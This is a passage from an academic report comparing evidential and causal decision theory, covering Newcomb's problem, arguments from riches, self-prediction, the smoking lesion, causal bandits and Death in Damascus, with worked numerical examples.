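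Lewis instead argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. He wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." If a predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth does not show that they chose well.

Lewis asked whether one-boxers had to accept that a predictor could arrange for irrational people to get rich, whatever rationality turned out to be. He concluded with regret that they didn't. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now leave a million dollars only for people it expects to make the wrong choice by EDT's standards. Anyone who believes the announcement has excellent evidence that this choice goes with a million dollars, which makes it the right choice by EDT's standards. The story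 contradicts itself because it requires the same choice to be both right and wrong.

An agent that uses CDT can therefore know, as it chooses, that people who choose as it does end up poor. An agent that uses EDT ends up poor only if the outcome surprises it. Lewis called the argument a standoff, because each side could keep its view of what the riches prove without contradicting itself.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. Both think rational choice has something to do with long-run winnings, but they disagree about which long runs to compare. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the average winnings are as follows.

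| | Million there 99% of the time | Million there 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

A one-boxer can expect the long run in the first column, and a two-boxer can expect the one in the second. Gallow's one-boxer compares what each of them would get, $990,000 against $11,000. His two-boxer objects that this compares people who had different amounts of money in front of them. She compares the figures within each column, where taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The table doesn't show which comparison is fair, and each character's answer follows from the decision theory they already hold.

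Comparing winnings can also count against EDT. In Wells's example, some people might take only the opaque box even after seeing that it was empty. People with this habit would average $900,000 without paying any fee, which is more than users of EDT would get. Everyone agrees that leaving the $1,000 behind in that situation is foolish. In reply to a similar case, Gallow's one-boxer says the comparison is unfair because only people with the same options, beliefs and desires face the same choice. This restriction is reasonable, but once she has made it, she can't dismiss the two-boxer's demand for a further restriction just by pointing to who got rich.

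Some philosophers accept the consequence. A review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* describes Greene's "success-first" approach, which is to look for the decision theory that best brings about what is of value. Applied to dispositions to choose, this approach favours taking one box even when both boxes are transparent. Someone who relies only on the argument that one-boxers end up richer may therefore arrive at a theory other than EDT.

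### Did both groups have the same chance?

Wells developed Lewis's reply with an example about eye colour. Suppose an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happen to take one box while everyone else takes both. The blue-eyed people get much richer because they had better opportunities, even though they leave $1,000 behind every time. Wells argued that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers also get rich because they had better opportunities, since they tend to have the kind of brain that the predictor rewards.

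The comparison is less damaging to EDT than it looks. People know their eye colour, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it, and an EDT agent would take both boxes in this example. Someone facing Newcomb's predictor hasn't seen the scan, and their choice may be the best evidence they have about what it showed.

Wells then looked for a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and users of EDT still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast which the agent will do and has set a light accordingly:

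- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the bill and the predictor expects the agent to buy it, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that uses EDT assigns these values to its options, leaving out the fee:

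| | Buy the box for $3,000 | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and the agent buys the box, the predictor must have expected it to buy, and the box must contain the cheque, since otherwise the light would be off. If the light is off and the agent takes the box for free, the box must contain the bill. So buying is better news than not buying whether the light is on or off, but worse news if the agent doesn't look. Schwarz's principle rules out this pattern. Here the pattern leads the agent to pay $2,000 not to look, because it knows it would buy the box after looking, and it loses $1,000 on average. An agent that uses CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

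An EDT agent wouldn't need to pay if it could commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replied that CDT agents can't commit in this example either, and they still do better.

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argued that the example could stand for any of four decision problems, and that users of EDT do at least as well as users of CDT in all of them. He also described a case in which users of CDT have the same opportunities as users of EDT but do worse. Ahmed's main complaint, as Weatherson explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), is that the agents have different evidence about what looking at the light will lead to, because when they decide whether to look, one expects to use EDT afterwards and the other expects to use CDT.

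Weatherson thinks this complaint would also defeat the original argument from riches, because Newcomb's agents have different beliefs too. The one-boxer thinks the opaque box is full and the two-boxer thinks it is empty. But Ahmed can reply that these two agents agree about how likely the million is given each choice and disagree only about which choice they will make, whereas Wells's agents disagree about what to expect if they both choose to look at the light.

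Weatherson's own example avoids this difficulty. Only the agent sees how a fair coin lands. The agent announces "up" or "down", and then a predictor guesses how the coin landed. The predictor has already forecast what the agent would announce for heads and for tails. If the announcement is uninformative or unexpected, the predictor guesses at random.

If the coin lands heads, every agent announces "up", because "up" pays 40 if the predictor guesses heads and 400 if it guesses tails, while "down" pays nothing. If the coin lands tails, "up" pays 40 if the predictor guesses heads and 28 if it guesses tails, and "down" pays 0 or 44.

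Suppose the coin lands tails. An EDT agent reasons that if it announces "down", the predictor has probably foreseen this and will guess tails, for a payoff of 44. If it announces "up", the predictor has probably foreseen that it would say "up" either way and will guess at random, for an average of 34. So it announces "down". Its announcements therefore always reveal how the coin landed, and it gets only 40 on heads, for an overall average of 42. An agent following a version of CDT that Gallow proposed announces "up" both times. It averages only 34 on tails, but because the predictor can't tell how the coin landed, it averages 220 on heads and 127 overall.

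If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, EDT does better, even though that number doesn't affect what either agent should announce after tails. Weatherson concluded that supporters of EDT can't coherently argue from riches. He didn't offer his example as an argument against EDT itself, since the comparison shows which theory would have been best to adopt beforehand, not which announcement is right once the coin has landed.

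Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gave a different argument against the reply about opportunities. It uses a case from Harry Frankfurt, in which a man named Black wants Jones to do something and will step in if Jones shows signs of choosing otherwise. Jones does it of his own accord, so Black never steps in, but many philosophers think Jones still had no opportunity to do anything else.

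In Ahmed's version, Jones can press M, which pays nothing, or O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain detects a pattern that always occurs before someone chooses M. If the pattern appears, Black resets the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argued that Jones could have pressed M, and that Black had made sure Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting the million. It follows that Jones had an opportunity to get the million and can't blame a lack of opportunity for not getting it.

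A two-boxer can avoid the argument by denying that Black takes away any opportunities and insisting that Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M without the pattern. Ahmed claimed only that one can't combine the usual view of Frankfurt's case with the reply about opportunities. His argument therefore gives anyone who holds both views a reason to give one up, but it doesn't give other two-boxers a reason to change their minds.

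### A prisoner whose partner is a near-copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma makes one-boxing attractive to some people who would otherwise take both boxes. Suppose your accomplice is so like you that you are 99 per cent confident you will both make the same choice. With the same prison terms as before, you should expect to serve 4.95 years conditional on confessing and 1.07 years conditional on staying silent.

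Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double of himself in another half of the universe, who must do whatever Leslie does. If Leslie wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird here. He didn't claim that this "quasi-causing" was true causation, but he thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

You and an exact double will either both serve five years or both serve one. Leslie's supporters will ask why it should matter that you would go free if you confessed and your double stayed silent, since that can't happen. Supporters of CDT deny that being guaranteed a matching choice is as good as causing one. They argue that your double is making a separate choice, which nothing you do will change, and that you will serve less time if you confess, whatever the double does. This argument is the same however closely the two of you resemble each other.

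The example does give people with divided intuitions a reason to reconsider them. Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems, so someone who would stay silent with a near-copy but take both boxes from a predictor has to explain the difference or change one answer. The argument doesn't show which answer to change. Lewis kept to two-boxing, and Leslie thought Lewis had failed to appreciate the force of his own points.

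### What philosophers answer

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a 2020 survey that put 100 questions to around 2,000 philosophers. The figures in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* leave out people who skipped the question about Newcomb's problem or didn't know enough about it. Of the remaining 1,071, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists, the figures were 73 per cent and 21 per cent.

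*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* covers all the polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find. Most of those outside philosophy were fairly evenly split, with a slight tendency towards taking one box.

These figures measure how much people disagree, not who is right. The arguments may have persuaded the specialists to take both boxes, or people who already favoured taking both may be more likely to become decision theorists. Even among the specialists, about one in five favours taking one box.

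## What may an agent infer from its own inclinations?

In the figures for Newcomb's problem, one agent was 90 per cent sure, while still deciding, that it would take one box. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that such a probability has any use in deliberation. If they are right, an agent should not use its leanings to predict its choice, and so should not use them to infer what is in the opaque box.

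### Deciding and predicting

Spohn and Levi both relied on the idea that the bets people would accept reveal their beliefs. Someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains. In 1977 Spohn observed that bets on one's own acts don't reveal beliefs in this way. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (2002), illustrates the point with an agent that prefers B to A, but would do A for a net gain of more than 4. It will accept a bet on A that costs 10 and returns 15, because it can do A and come out 5 ahead. It will refuse a bet on A that costs 4 and returns 6, because the odds are the same but the gain is only 2. We can therefore learn from its bets how much it would have to gain to do A, but not how likely it thinks A is.

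Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, and someone offers it a bet that pays out if it chooses *a*. It can choose *a* and collect, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If betting prices measure belief, the agent is certain that it will choose *a*. Levi also held that an act is no longer an option for an agent that is certain it won't perform it. So *b* is no longer an option, and the only options left are the ones the agent would have chosen anyway. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out. Levi avoided this by denying that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its options. He allowed that it could do so without contradicting itself, but thought the probabilities would serve no purpose, since the agent couldn't use them to work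 out what its options were worth.

Rabinowicz found a gap in each argument. The agent accepts Spohn's bet only because it is certain that it will then do A, which is already a prediction of its own choice. Against Levi, he pointed out that an agent may be willing to bet on *a* and do *a* without being willing to bet on *a*. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answered that a deliberating agent controls both the act and the bet, so it has no reason for such doubts. If so, its bets reflect its control over the act, which makes them a poor measure of what it believes. One could just as well conclude that deliberating agents have probabilities for their choices but that their bets don't reveal them.

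In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek objected to Levi's other steps. An agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally. Even if it is, it may not know what it will choose, because it may still be working out which option is rational. A diner who is certain she will order the red wine can still order the white.

He also gave everyday examples of people who seem to have the probabilities that Levi and Spohn ruled out. A diner still reading the wine list can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Someone torn between job offers from two universities becomes more likely to accept one of them when it raises its salary by $10,000, even though they haven't decided yet.

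Some agents may be unable to predict themselves. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if nothing in how it decides is random. But this is a limit on prediction, and an agent that did the opposite of whatever it firmly predicted could still think each option fairly likely.

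Hájek's most useful objection for Newcomb's problem is that an agent with no probability for one thing can be left without probabilities for others. If an agent expects its twin to choose as it does, and has no probability for its own choice, it can't have one for its twin's. The same applies to the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent's probability of taking one box is p, its probability that the opaque box contains the million must be 0.01 + 0.98p, so it can't assign that probability without a value for p.

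Levi welcomed this kind of consequence. He described the predictor's reliability as the probability that the agent makes a certain choice, given that the predictor forecast it. An EDT agent needs the probability of the forecast given the choice, and it can't work that out without knowing how often the predictor forecasts each choice. Suppose the predictor's forecasts of one-boxing and of two-boxing are each right 99 per cent of the time. Given one-boxing, the million is 99 per cent likely if the predictor forecasts one-boxing half the time, but only 50 per cent likely if it does so one time in a hundred. But an agent that knows how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing can calculate p, which Levi didn't allow. He concluded that these stories don't describe proper decision problems, and so can't show a conflict between EDT and CDT.

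This argument works against only one way of describing the problem. If we state the predictor's accuracy for each choice, as in the earlier calculations, an EDT agent has what it needs because, as Rabinowicz notes, it uses only the probabilities of consequences given acts. A CDT agent doesn't need p either. The formula in Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) assigns weights to dependency hypotheses but not to acts, and two-boxing has the higher expected utility whatever the weights are. The dispute about Newcomb's problem would therefore remain even if Levi were right about prediction.

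Huw Price defended Levi's thesis on different grounds, claiming that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek replied that the agent usually has better evidence than anyone else. It remembers what it did in similar situations, and it may feel a slight inclination, or "tickle", that nobody else can detect. Price later suggested that the agent may have beliefs about its choice as long as those beliefs don't guide the choice.

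In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova argues that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the view he was attacking. As Vavova states it, the view is that a deliberating agent shouldn't take into account evidence about what it is likely to do. This is partly right, since "I'll probably order the red" is not a reason to order the red. But an inclination can also be evidence of something else, such as an illness or a rigged machine, and an agent that ignored it for that purpose would be discarding information.

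### Acts the agent is sure it won't perform

If agents are allowed to predict their own choices, they may become very confident in those predictions, which is a problem for EDT. Conditioning on an act with probability zero means dividing by zero, so EDT leaves the value of such an act undefined. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. An accurate enough description of both gives probability zero to every act except the one the program will perform. A program using EDT with this description could not compare that act with any alternative.

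One repair is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Hájek has long argued for this on other grounds, and Rabinowicz allows it. A robot could then assign a probability to rain given that it turns the thermostat up, even if it was certain that it would not do so. This avoids dividing by zero but doesn't settle what the probability should be.

The other repair is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein show that this can produce odd verdicts, using an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the robot in the office is in a similar position. On a wet day with tea, a high thermostat is worth 30 and a low one 20, but the robot thinks that only damage to its memory would make it turn the thermostat up, and such damage would reduce the value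 by 100. Conditional on turning it up, the robot expects 30 − 100 = −70, so it leaves the office cold.

A CDT agent in the robot's place would treat the tiny chance of damage as fixed and turn up the heating. The EDT agent's verdict is also self-reinforcing. If the robot turned up the thermostat because it had worked out that the owner would like a warm room, that would not be a sign of damage. But the robot never does this, so it never gets evidence that it can.

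A supporter of EDT could say that the robot has described its option too crudely, and should condition on turning the thermostat up *after calculating that this was best*, which is little evidence of cosmic rays. This reply is good if the robot knows enough about how it reaches its decisions, and the best-known defence of EDT includes the same condition.

### The smoking lesion

In a standard objection to EDT, some people have a genetic lesion that makes them more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In many versions, smoking itself does no harm. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80 per cent of people with it smoke, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. Of the people with the lesion, 60 per cent get cancer, compared with 10 per cent of those without it, whether or not they smoke. The pleasure of smoking has a utility of 10, and cancer has a utility of −100.

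On these figures, 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion, so 50 per cent of smokers get cancer (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1), compared with 20 per cent of non-smokers. An agent that conditions on its act values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and not smoking at −20, so it abstains. An agent that uses CDT keeps the probability of the lesion at one half, which makes cancer 35 per cent likely either way. It values smoking at −25 and not smoking at −35, so it smokes.

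Abstaining does not remove the lesion, and it seems foolish to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about one's genes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, chose the example for teaching because it seems relatively uncontroversial. That makes it a harder case for EDT than Newcomb's problem, where many people agree with EDT's verdict.

Ellery Eells defended EDT by asking what an agent in this position would know about itself. The lesion must influence people's choices somehow, so suppose it gives them a craving they can feel. Ninety per cent of people with the lesion have the craving, as do 10 per cent of people without the lesion. Seven in eight people with the craving smoke, as do one in eight people without it. (These figures fit the ones above, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8.) An agent that knows whether it has the craving can now redo the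 calculation.

| | Chance of lesion | Chance of cancer | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 90% | 55% | −45 | −55 |
| No craving | 10% | 15% | −5 | −15 |

Among people with the craving, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without the craving. So once the agent has noticed whether it has the craving, its choice gives it no further evidence about cancer. A craving is evidence that it has the lesion, but abstaining wouldn't change that. The agent therefore smokes under EDT, as it would under CDT. This argument is called the *tickle defence*.

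Sjölander's model of the problem suggests a more general version. In the model, the choices of people who follow EDT or CDT depend only on their decision theory and beliefs. If the lesion affects neither, it doesn't influence whether these people smoke, so the correlation in the population must come from people who decide in some other way. An EDT agent that knew this about itself would have no reason to take its own smoking as a sign of the lesion, even if it felt no urge to smoke.

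The defence fails if the agent still learns something from its act. That can happen because the agent doesn't know itself well enough. It may not notice the craving, or the lesion may affect its choice after it has finished weighing its desires. With the values above, an EDT agent will abstain whenever smoking would still raise its probability of cancer by more than ten percentage points.

A choice can also provide evidence beyond the agent's inclinations when somebody has forecast the choice itself. Newcomb's predictor might be right 99 per cent of the time even among people who feel exactly the same pull towards one box. Most of the evidence then comes from the choice, so an EDT agent will take one box however well it knows its own desires. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argued that a deliberating agent's beliefs about what it is about to do are so closely tied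 to the causes of the act that the agent can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. He still concluded that Newcomb problems are real counterexamples to EDT, and didn't offer this argument as a defence of it.

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case that the tickle defence can't handle. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and can predict perfectly from the system's source code whether it would pay $100 million on request. The researcher asks for the money in only two situations:

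- There is no scandal, and the system would pay.
- There is a scandal, and the system would refuse.

The request explains all this without revealing which situation has occurred. If the system uses EDT, it reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, whereas refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Knowing its own desires doesn't help, because the researcher has linked the scandal to what the system finally does, not to anything it feels beforehand.

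A system that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6 per cent of cases with no scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. One that would refuse loses an average of only $0.6 million. Anyone who defends one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer has to explain why EDT agents' larger losses don't count against EDT here.

### Learning from an intention, then going against it

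The smoker in Eells's defence does two things. It treats its craving as evidence, and then it compares smoking with not smoking while keeping what it has learned. An agent can use this as a general method, and in a causal model it has three steps:

1. Update the probabilities of the hidden factors on all the evidence, including what one is inclined to do.
2. Change the act to each alternative in turn, by intervention, so that the change says nothing more about the hidden factors.
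3. Predict the result of each alternative, using the probabilities from the first step.

Boutilier had asked for the same order. His robot draws its conclusions from the thermostat before it treats the setting as open. His first step produces firm beliefs instead of probabilities. His third step is very short because an act in his logic has no further effects to predict, so the robot only looks up the result in its ranking.

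*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives an example in which this method makes a large difference. A casino has two new slot machines. It has discovered that two factors together determine which one a gambler will naturally choose: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. All four combinations are equally common, and the gamblers don't know the pattern. The machines sense both factors and adjust their payouts. The table shows the chance of winning, with the gambler's natural choice in bold.

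| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time. Government inspectors recruit gamblers, assign them machines at random, and find that each machine pays out exactly 30 per cent of the time. But anyone who watches ordinary gamblers sees them win only 15 per cent of the time, the average of the four bold figures. Neither set of data favours one machine over the other. When Bareinboim and colleagues ran standard learning algorithms on the problem, they did no better than choosing a machine by coin toss.

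A gambler can do much better by noticing which machine they were about to play. If it was machine 1, they are in the first or last column and would win 15 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 45 per cent on machine 2. If it was machine 2, they are in one of the middle columns and the rates are reversed. So they should always play the other machine. Bareinboim and colleagues give the winning rates for natural and random play, and the 45 per cent for going against one's intention follows from their table.

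| Way of choosing | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Follow one's intention | 15% |
| Choose at random | 30% |
| Go against one's intention | 45% |

Their rule is to choose the act *a* that maximises

E(Y_a | X = x)

where x is the act the agent was about to perform, and Y_a is the reward it would get if it performed *a* instead. The agent conditions on its intention and intervenes on its act. To learn these values, one can stop gamblers just before they play, record which machine they were heading for, and only then assign them one at random. The inspectors would have caught the casino if they had asked that one extra question.

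In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm called Thompson sampling won about 150 fewer times than it would have by always playing the better machine. Choosing at random would be expected to do equally badly, since it wins 15 fewer times per hundred plays. A version that took the intention into account fell short by about 11 wins. A third version, which also used the winning rates of ordinary gamblers to learn what happens when people follow their intentions, fell short by about one.

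Avoiding the machine that looks worse is not always best. In a second example, ordinary gamblers win 40 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 15 per cent on machine 2, so machine 1 looks far better to someone watching. Under random assignment, machine 2 is slightly ahead, with 37.5 per cent against 35 per cent. But gamblers heading for machine 1 would win 60 per cent of the time on machine 2, and gamblers heading for machine 2 would win 30 per cent of the time on machine 1. They should all switch, and they would then win 45 per cent of the time on average. They would win less often if they all played the machine with the better record in either kind of data.

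CDT allows an agent to use what it knows about itself. A CDT agent that has noticed its intention uses the updated probabilities and switches machines. So does an EDT agent, because once it knows which machine it was heading for, the machine it actually plays is no further evidence about whether it is drunk. Agents who rely on the average effect of each machine win only 30 per cent of the time because they leave out the first of the three steps. That is a mistake under both theories, so the example doesn't count against CDT.

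The method also depends on a first impulse that the agent's later reasoning hasn't affected. The casino's machines respond to drink and blinking lights, so they don't adjust when a gambler switches machines. If they predicted the gambler's final choice and made that machine pay less, going against the first intention would not help, and each new decision would be a reason to reconsider. Newcomb's predictor also forecasts the final choice, but there the rule consistently recommends taking both boxes. An agent that notices a pull towards one box becomes more hopeful about the million, then takes both. A supporter of EDT will say that this last change of mind is also evidence, and that the agent has stopped updating too early.

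Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, place the idea in a general theory of agents that learn by trial and error. They add imagining to seeing and doing. In imagining, an agent asks what would have happened if it had acted differently, given what did happen. Answering the gambler's question requires imagining, because the question combines an actual intention with a different act. Their *counterfactual decision criterion* lets an agent's choice depend on what it first intended to do, and they recommend it for agents that have biases and face adversaries. They also study how to balance the benefit of overruling an agent's intentions against the agent's autonomy.

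### Personal decision theory

Sjölander goes further and proposes that an agent should consider everything that makes its own case different from other people's. He represents an agent by the values of all the background factors, ε, that determine what happens to it, and defines three theories by what the agent tries to maximise:

- Under EDT, it maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility of people who perform act *a*.
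- Under CDT, it maximises E(U(a)), the average utility there would be if everyone performed *a*.
- Under *personal decision theory* (PDT), it maximises the utility it expects that it would itself get from *a*, given its own ε.

In each case, the agent works with its own model of these quantities, which may be wrong.

He complains that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without saying what "better" means. He takes the position of a policy-maker who could make everybody use a certain decision theory, for example through education. He scores a theory d by the average utility there would be if everyone used it, written E(U(d)).

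Sjölander assumes that agents' models are correct in the respects that matter for the theory they use, and that a decision theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to perform. From these assumptions, he proves that PDT scores at least as well as any other theory, and shows that CDT does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to act alike, which includes EDT as he defines it.

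Suppose 60 per cent of people would be better off smoking and 40 per cent would be better off not smoking, and the better outcome is worth 1 and the worse one 0. If everyone used CDT, they would all smoke, because that is better on average, and the policy-maker would record a score of 0.6. If everyone used PDT, each person would do what suited them, and the score would be 1.

PDT wins this comparison because its users know more. Under the first assumption, they have a correct model of what each act would bring them personally, while users of EDT and CDT have correct averages for the whole population. The slot machine example shows how much this favours PDT. Someone who uses CDT in Sjölander's sense wins 30 per cent of the time, and someone who also takes account of their intention wins 45 per cent. Since ε includes whatever settles each payout, a PDT user with a correct model would know before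 playing which machine was going to pay, and would lose only if neither was going to. If the two machines' payouts are independent, the PDT user would win 53.5 per cent of the time.

Most decision theorists wouldn't say the less informed agents are using EDT and CDT, because the probabilities in Jeffrey's and Lewis's formulas are the agent's own and reflect whatever it knows about itself. Sjölander suspects that some authors intended this personal reading, but he found no clear statement of it. He also points out that a perfectly informed agent doesn't need the distinction between evidential and causal utility, because it already knows what would follow from each act. So his theorem is a good argument for using personal information, but it doesn't settle how an agent should choose when some of that information is missing, which is when EDT and CDT disagree.

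The result that CDT beats EDT depends a good deal on how the comparison is set up. If a theory leads everyone to perform the same act, and affects them in no other way, its score is the average utility there would be if everyone performed that act. CDT users maximise this quantity by definition. EDT users rely on the correlation between smoking and cancer in the actual population, where some people smoke because of the lesion. If a policy-maker made everyone use EDT, and the lesion affected neither their theory nor their beliefs, that correlation would disappear. An EDT agent that knew about the policy could use the general version of the tickle defence, and would smoke.

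In Newcomb's problem, the same measure can favour EDT. Sjölander allows a person's decision theory to influence the prediction, perhaps by affecting their eye movements or brain activity. This breaks his second assumption, since the theory now affects how much money people get by a route other than their choice, and he no longer claims that PDT is optimal. Users of PDT and CDT take both boxes, and users of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone uses CDT than if everyone uses EDT. CDT then has the higher score when

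Δ < x/z

where x is the small sum and z the large one. (He assumes here that the predictor treats CDT and PDT users alike, so the two theories score the same.)

With $1,000 and $1 million, x/z is 0.001. If the choice of theory does not affect the prediction, following CDT yields $1,000 more than following EDT. If switching everyone from CDT to EDT would make a forecast of one-boxing even 0.2 percentage points more likely, EDT does better, because the extra chance of the million is worth $2,000. Between these two cases, a theory that tells people to choose at random might do better than both.

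A two-boxer can accept all of this. She can agree that a policy-maker should teach people to take one box if the predictor will notice the teaching, and still hold that someone who has reached the boxes should take both. Weatherson drew the same distinction with his coin example. Sjölander's measure ranks theories by what would happen if a policy-maker imposed them, so it ranks CDT higher when the policy-maker can no longer affect the prediction and EDT higher when they can. Using it to settle Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent should ask the policy-maker's question.

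## What if choosing an act is evidence against it?

An agent that uses CDT in Newcomb's problem can become certain it will take both boxes and still think taking both is better. In some other problems, it has a reason to change its mind as soon as it decides. The best-known example comes from the paper in which Gibbard and Harper introduced CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

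Now suppose the man knows about Death's appointment book, and knows he will die if and only if it lists the city he is in tomorrow. He also knows that the entry is weeks old and based on a very good prediction of where he will be. Travelling can't change the entry, but going to Aleppo is strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and likewise for staying in Damascus.

Suppose the prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city he chooses, and that survival is worth 100 and death 0. If his probability of going to Aleppo is p, his probability that the book says Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8p. CDT then values the two cities as follows:

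- Aleppo is worth 90 − 80p.
- Damascus is worth 10 + 80p.

Under CDT, if he is sure he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo is worth 90 and Damascus 10. If he is sure he will go to Aleppo, the values are reversed. The better choice under CDT is therefore whichever city he doesn't expect to be in. Under EDT, each city is worth 10 whatever he expects, so the verdict is stable, but he has no reason to prefer either city.

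### A goal that removes its own support

The same thing happens in Boutilier's logic. This derivation, too, is original to this report.

Let A be "the man goes to Aleppo" and let W be "the book says Aleppo". The man controls A but not W. In the best worlds, exactly one of A and W is true, because then he and Death are in different cities. He also believes by default that the book is right (A ↔ W).

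Suppose his knowledge base records that he will go to Aleppo. By default, he concludes that the book lists Aleppo. Like the agent in Newcomb's problem, he then sets aside A and A ↔ W, both of which he controls. He keeps W, which he can't influence. In the best worlds where the book lists Aleppo, he is in Damascus, so staying in Damascus is his CK-goal.

If he adopts this goal and records that he will stay, he concludes by default that the book lists Damascus, and his goal becomes Aleppo. He can alternate between the two goals forever. Beliefs in this logic are all or nothing, so he can't settle on an intermediate degree of belief.

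He does better if he records nothing about his choice. UI(KB) then contains only logical truths, and there are two best worlds, one for each city. His CK-goal is to be in the city that the book doesn't name. He controls whether that is true, but doesn't know which city would make it true. He can go to either city whether he is optimistic or cautious, since each choice leads to survival at best and death at worst.

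The robot in the office never got into such a loop because its evidence was the thermostat setting it found that morning, and no later decision could change what it had found. The man's evidence, by contrast, is a forecast of the decision he is still making.

### The psychopath button

In Death in Damascus, the two options are equally good, so it may not matter much that CDT can't settle on one. Andy Egan's 2007 examples are more troubling for CDT because one option looks much safer than the other. In the most famous, someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The person would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not if it means dying, and thinks that hardly anyone but a psychopath would press it.

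Suppose not pressing is worth 0, and pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −90 if it is. The agent currently assigns a probability of 0.05 to being a psychopath. That probability would rise to 0.95 if the agent learned that it was going to press, and fall to 0.01 if it learned that it wasn't.

- CDT values pressing at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5.
- EDT values pressing at 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85.

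So CDT favours pressing, given the agent's present beliefs. Egan thought pressing was plainly irrational, because an agent shouldn't choose an option it confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that Egan's examples refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does. He is right if the complaint is only that pressing the button is bad news, since taking both boxes is bad news too, and supporters of CDT have decided that this doesn't matter.

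Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, made a different complaint. He had no strong intuition about whether to press, but he noticed that an agent using CDT will regret its decision before acting on it. Once the agent is sure it will press, its probability of being a psychopath is 0.95, and pressing has an expected value of −85 under CDT. Once it is sure it won't press, the probability is 0.01, and the expected value of pressing is 9. Someone who has decided to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no such regret.

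EDT avoids the regret as long as the probabilities of the outcomes given each act stay the same during deliberation. Arntzenius still rejected EDT, partly because of an example in which Mary must bet on every game between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is sure that the Yankees will win 90 per cent of the games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

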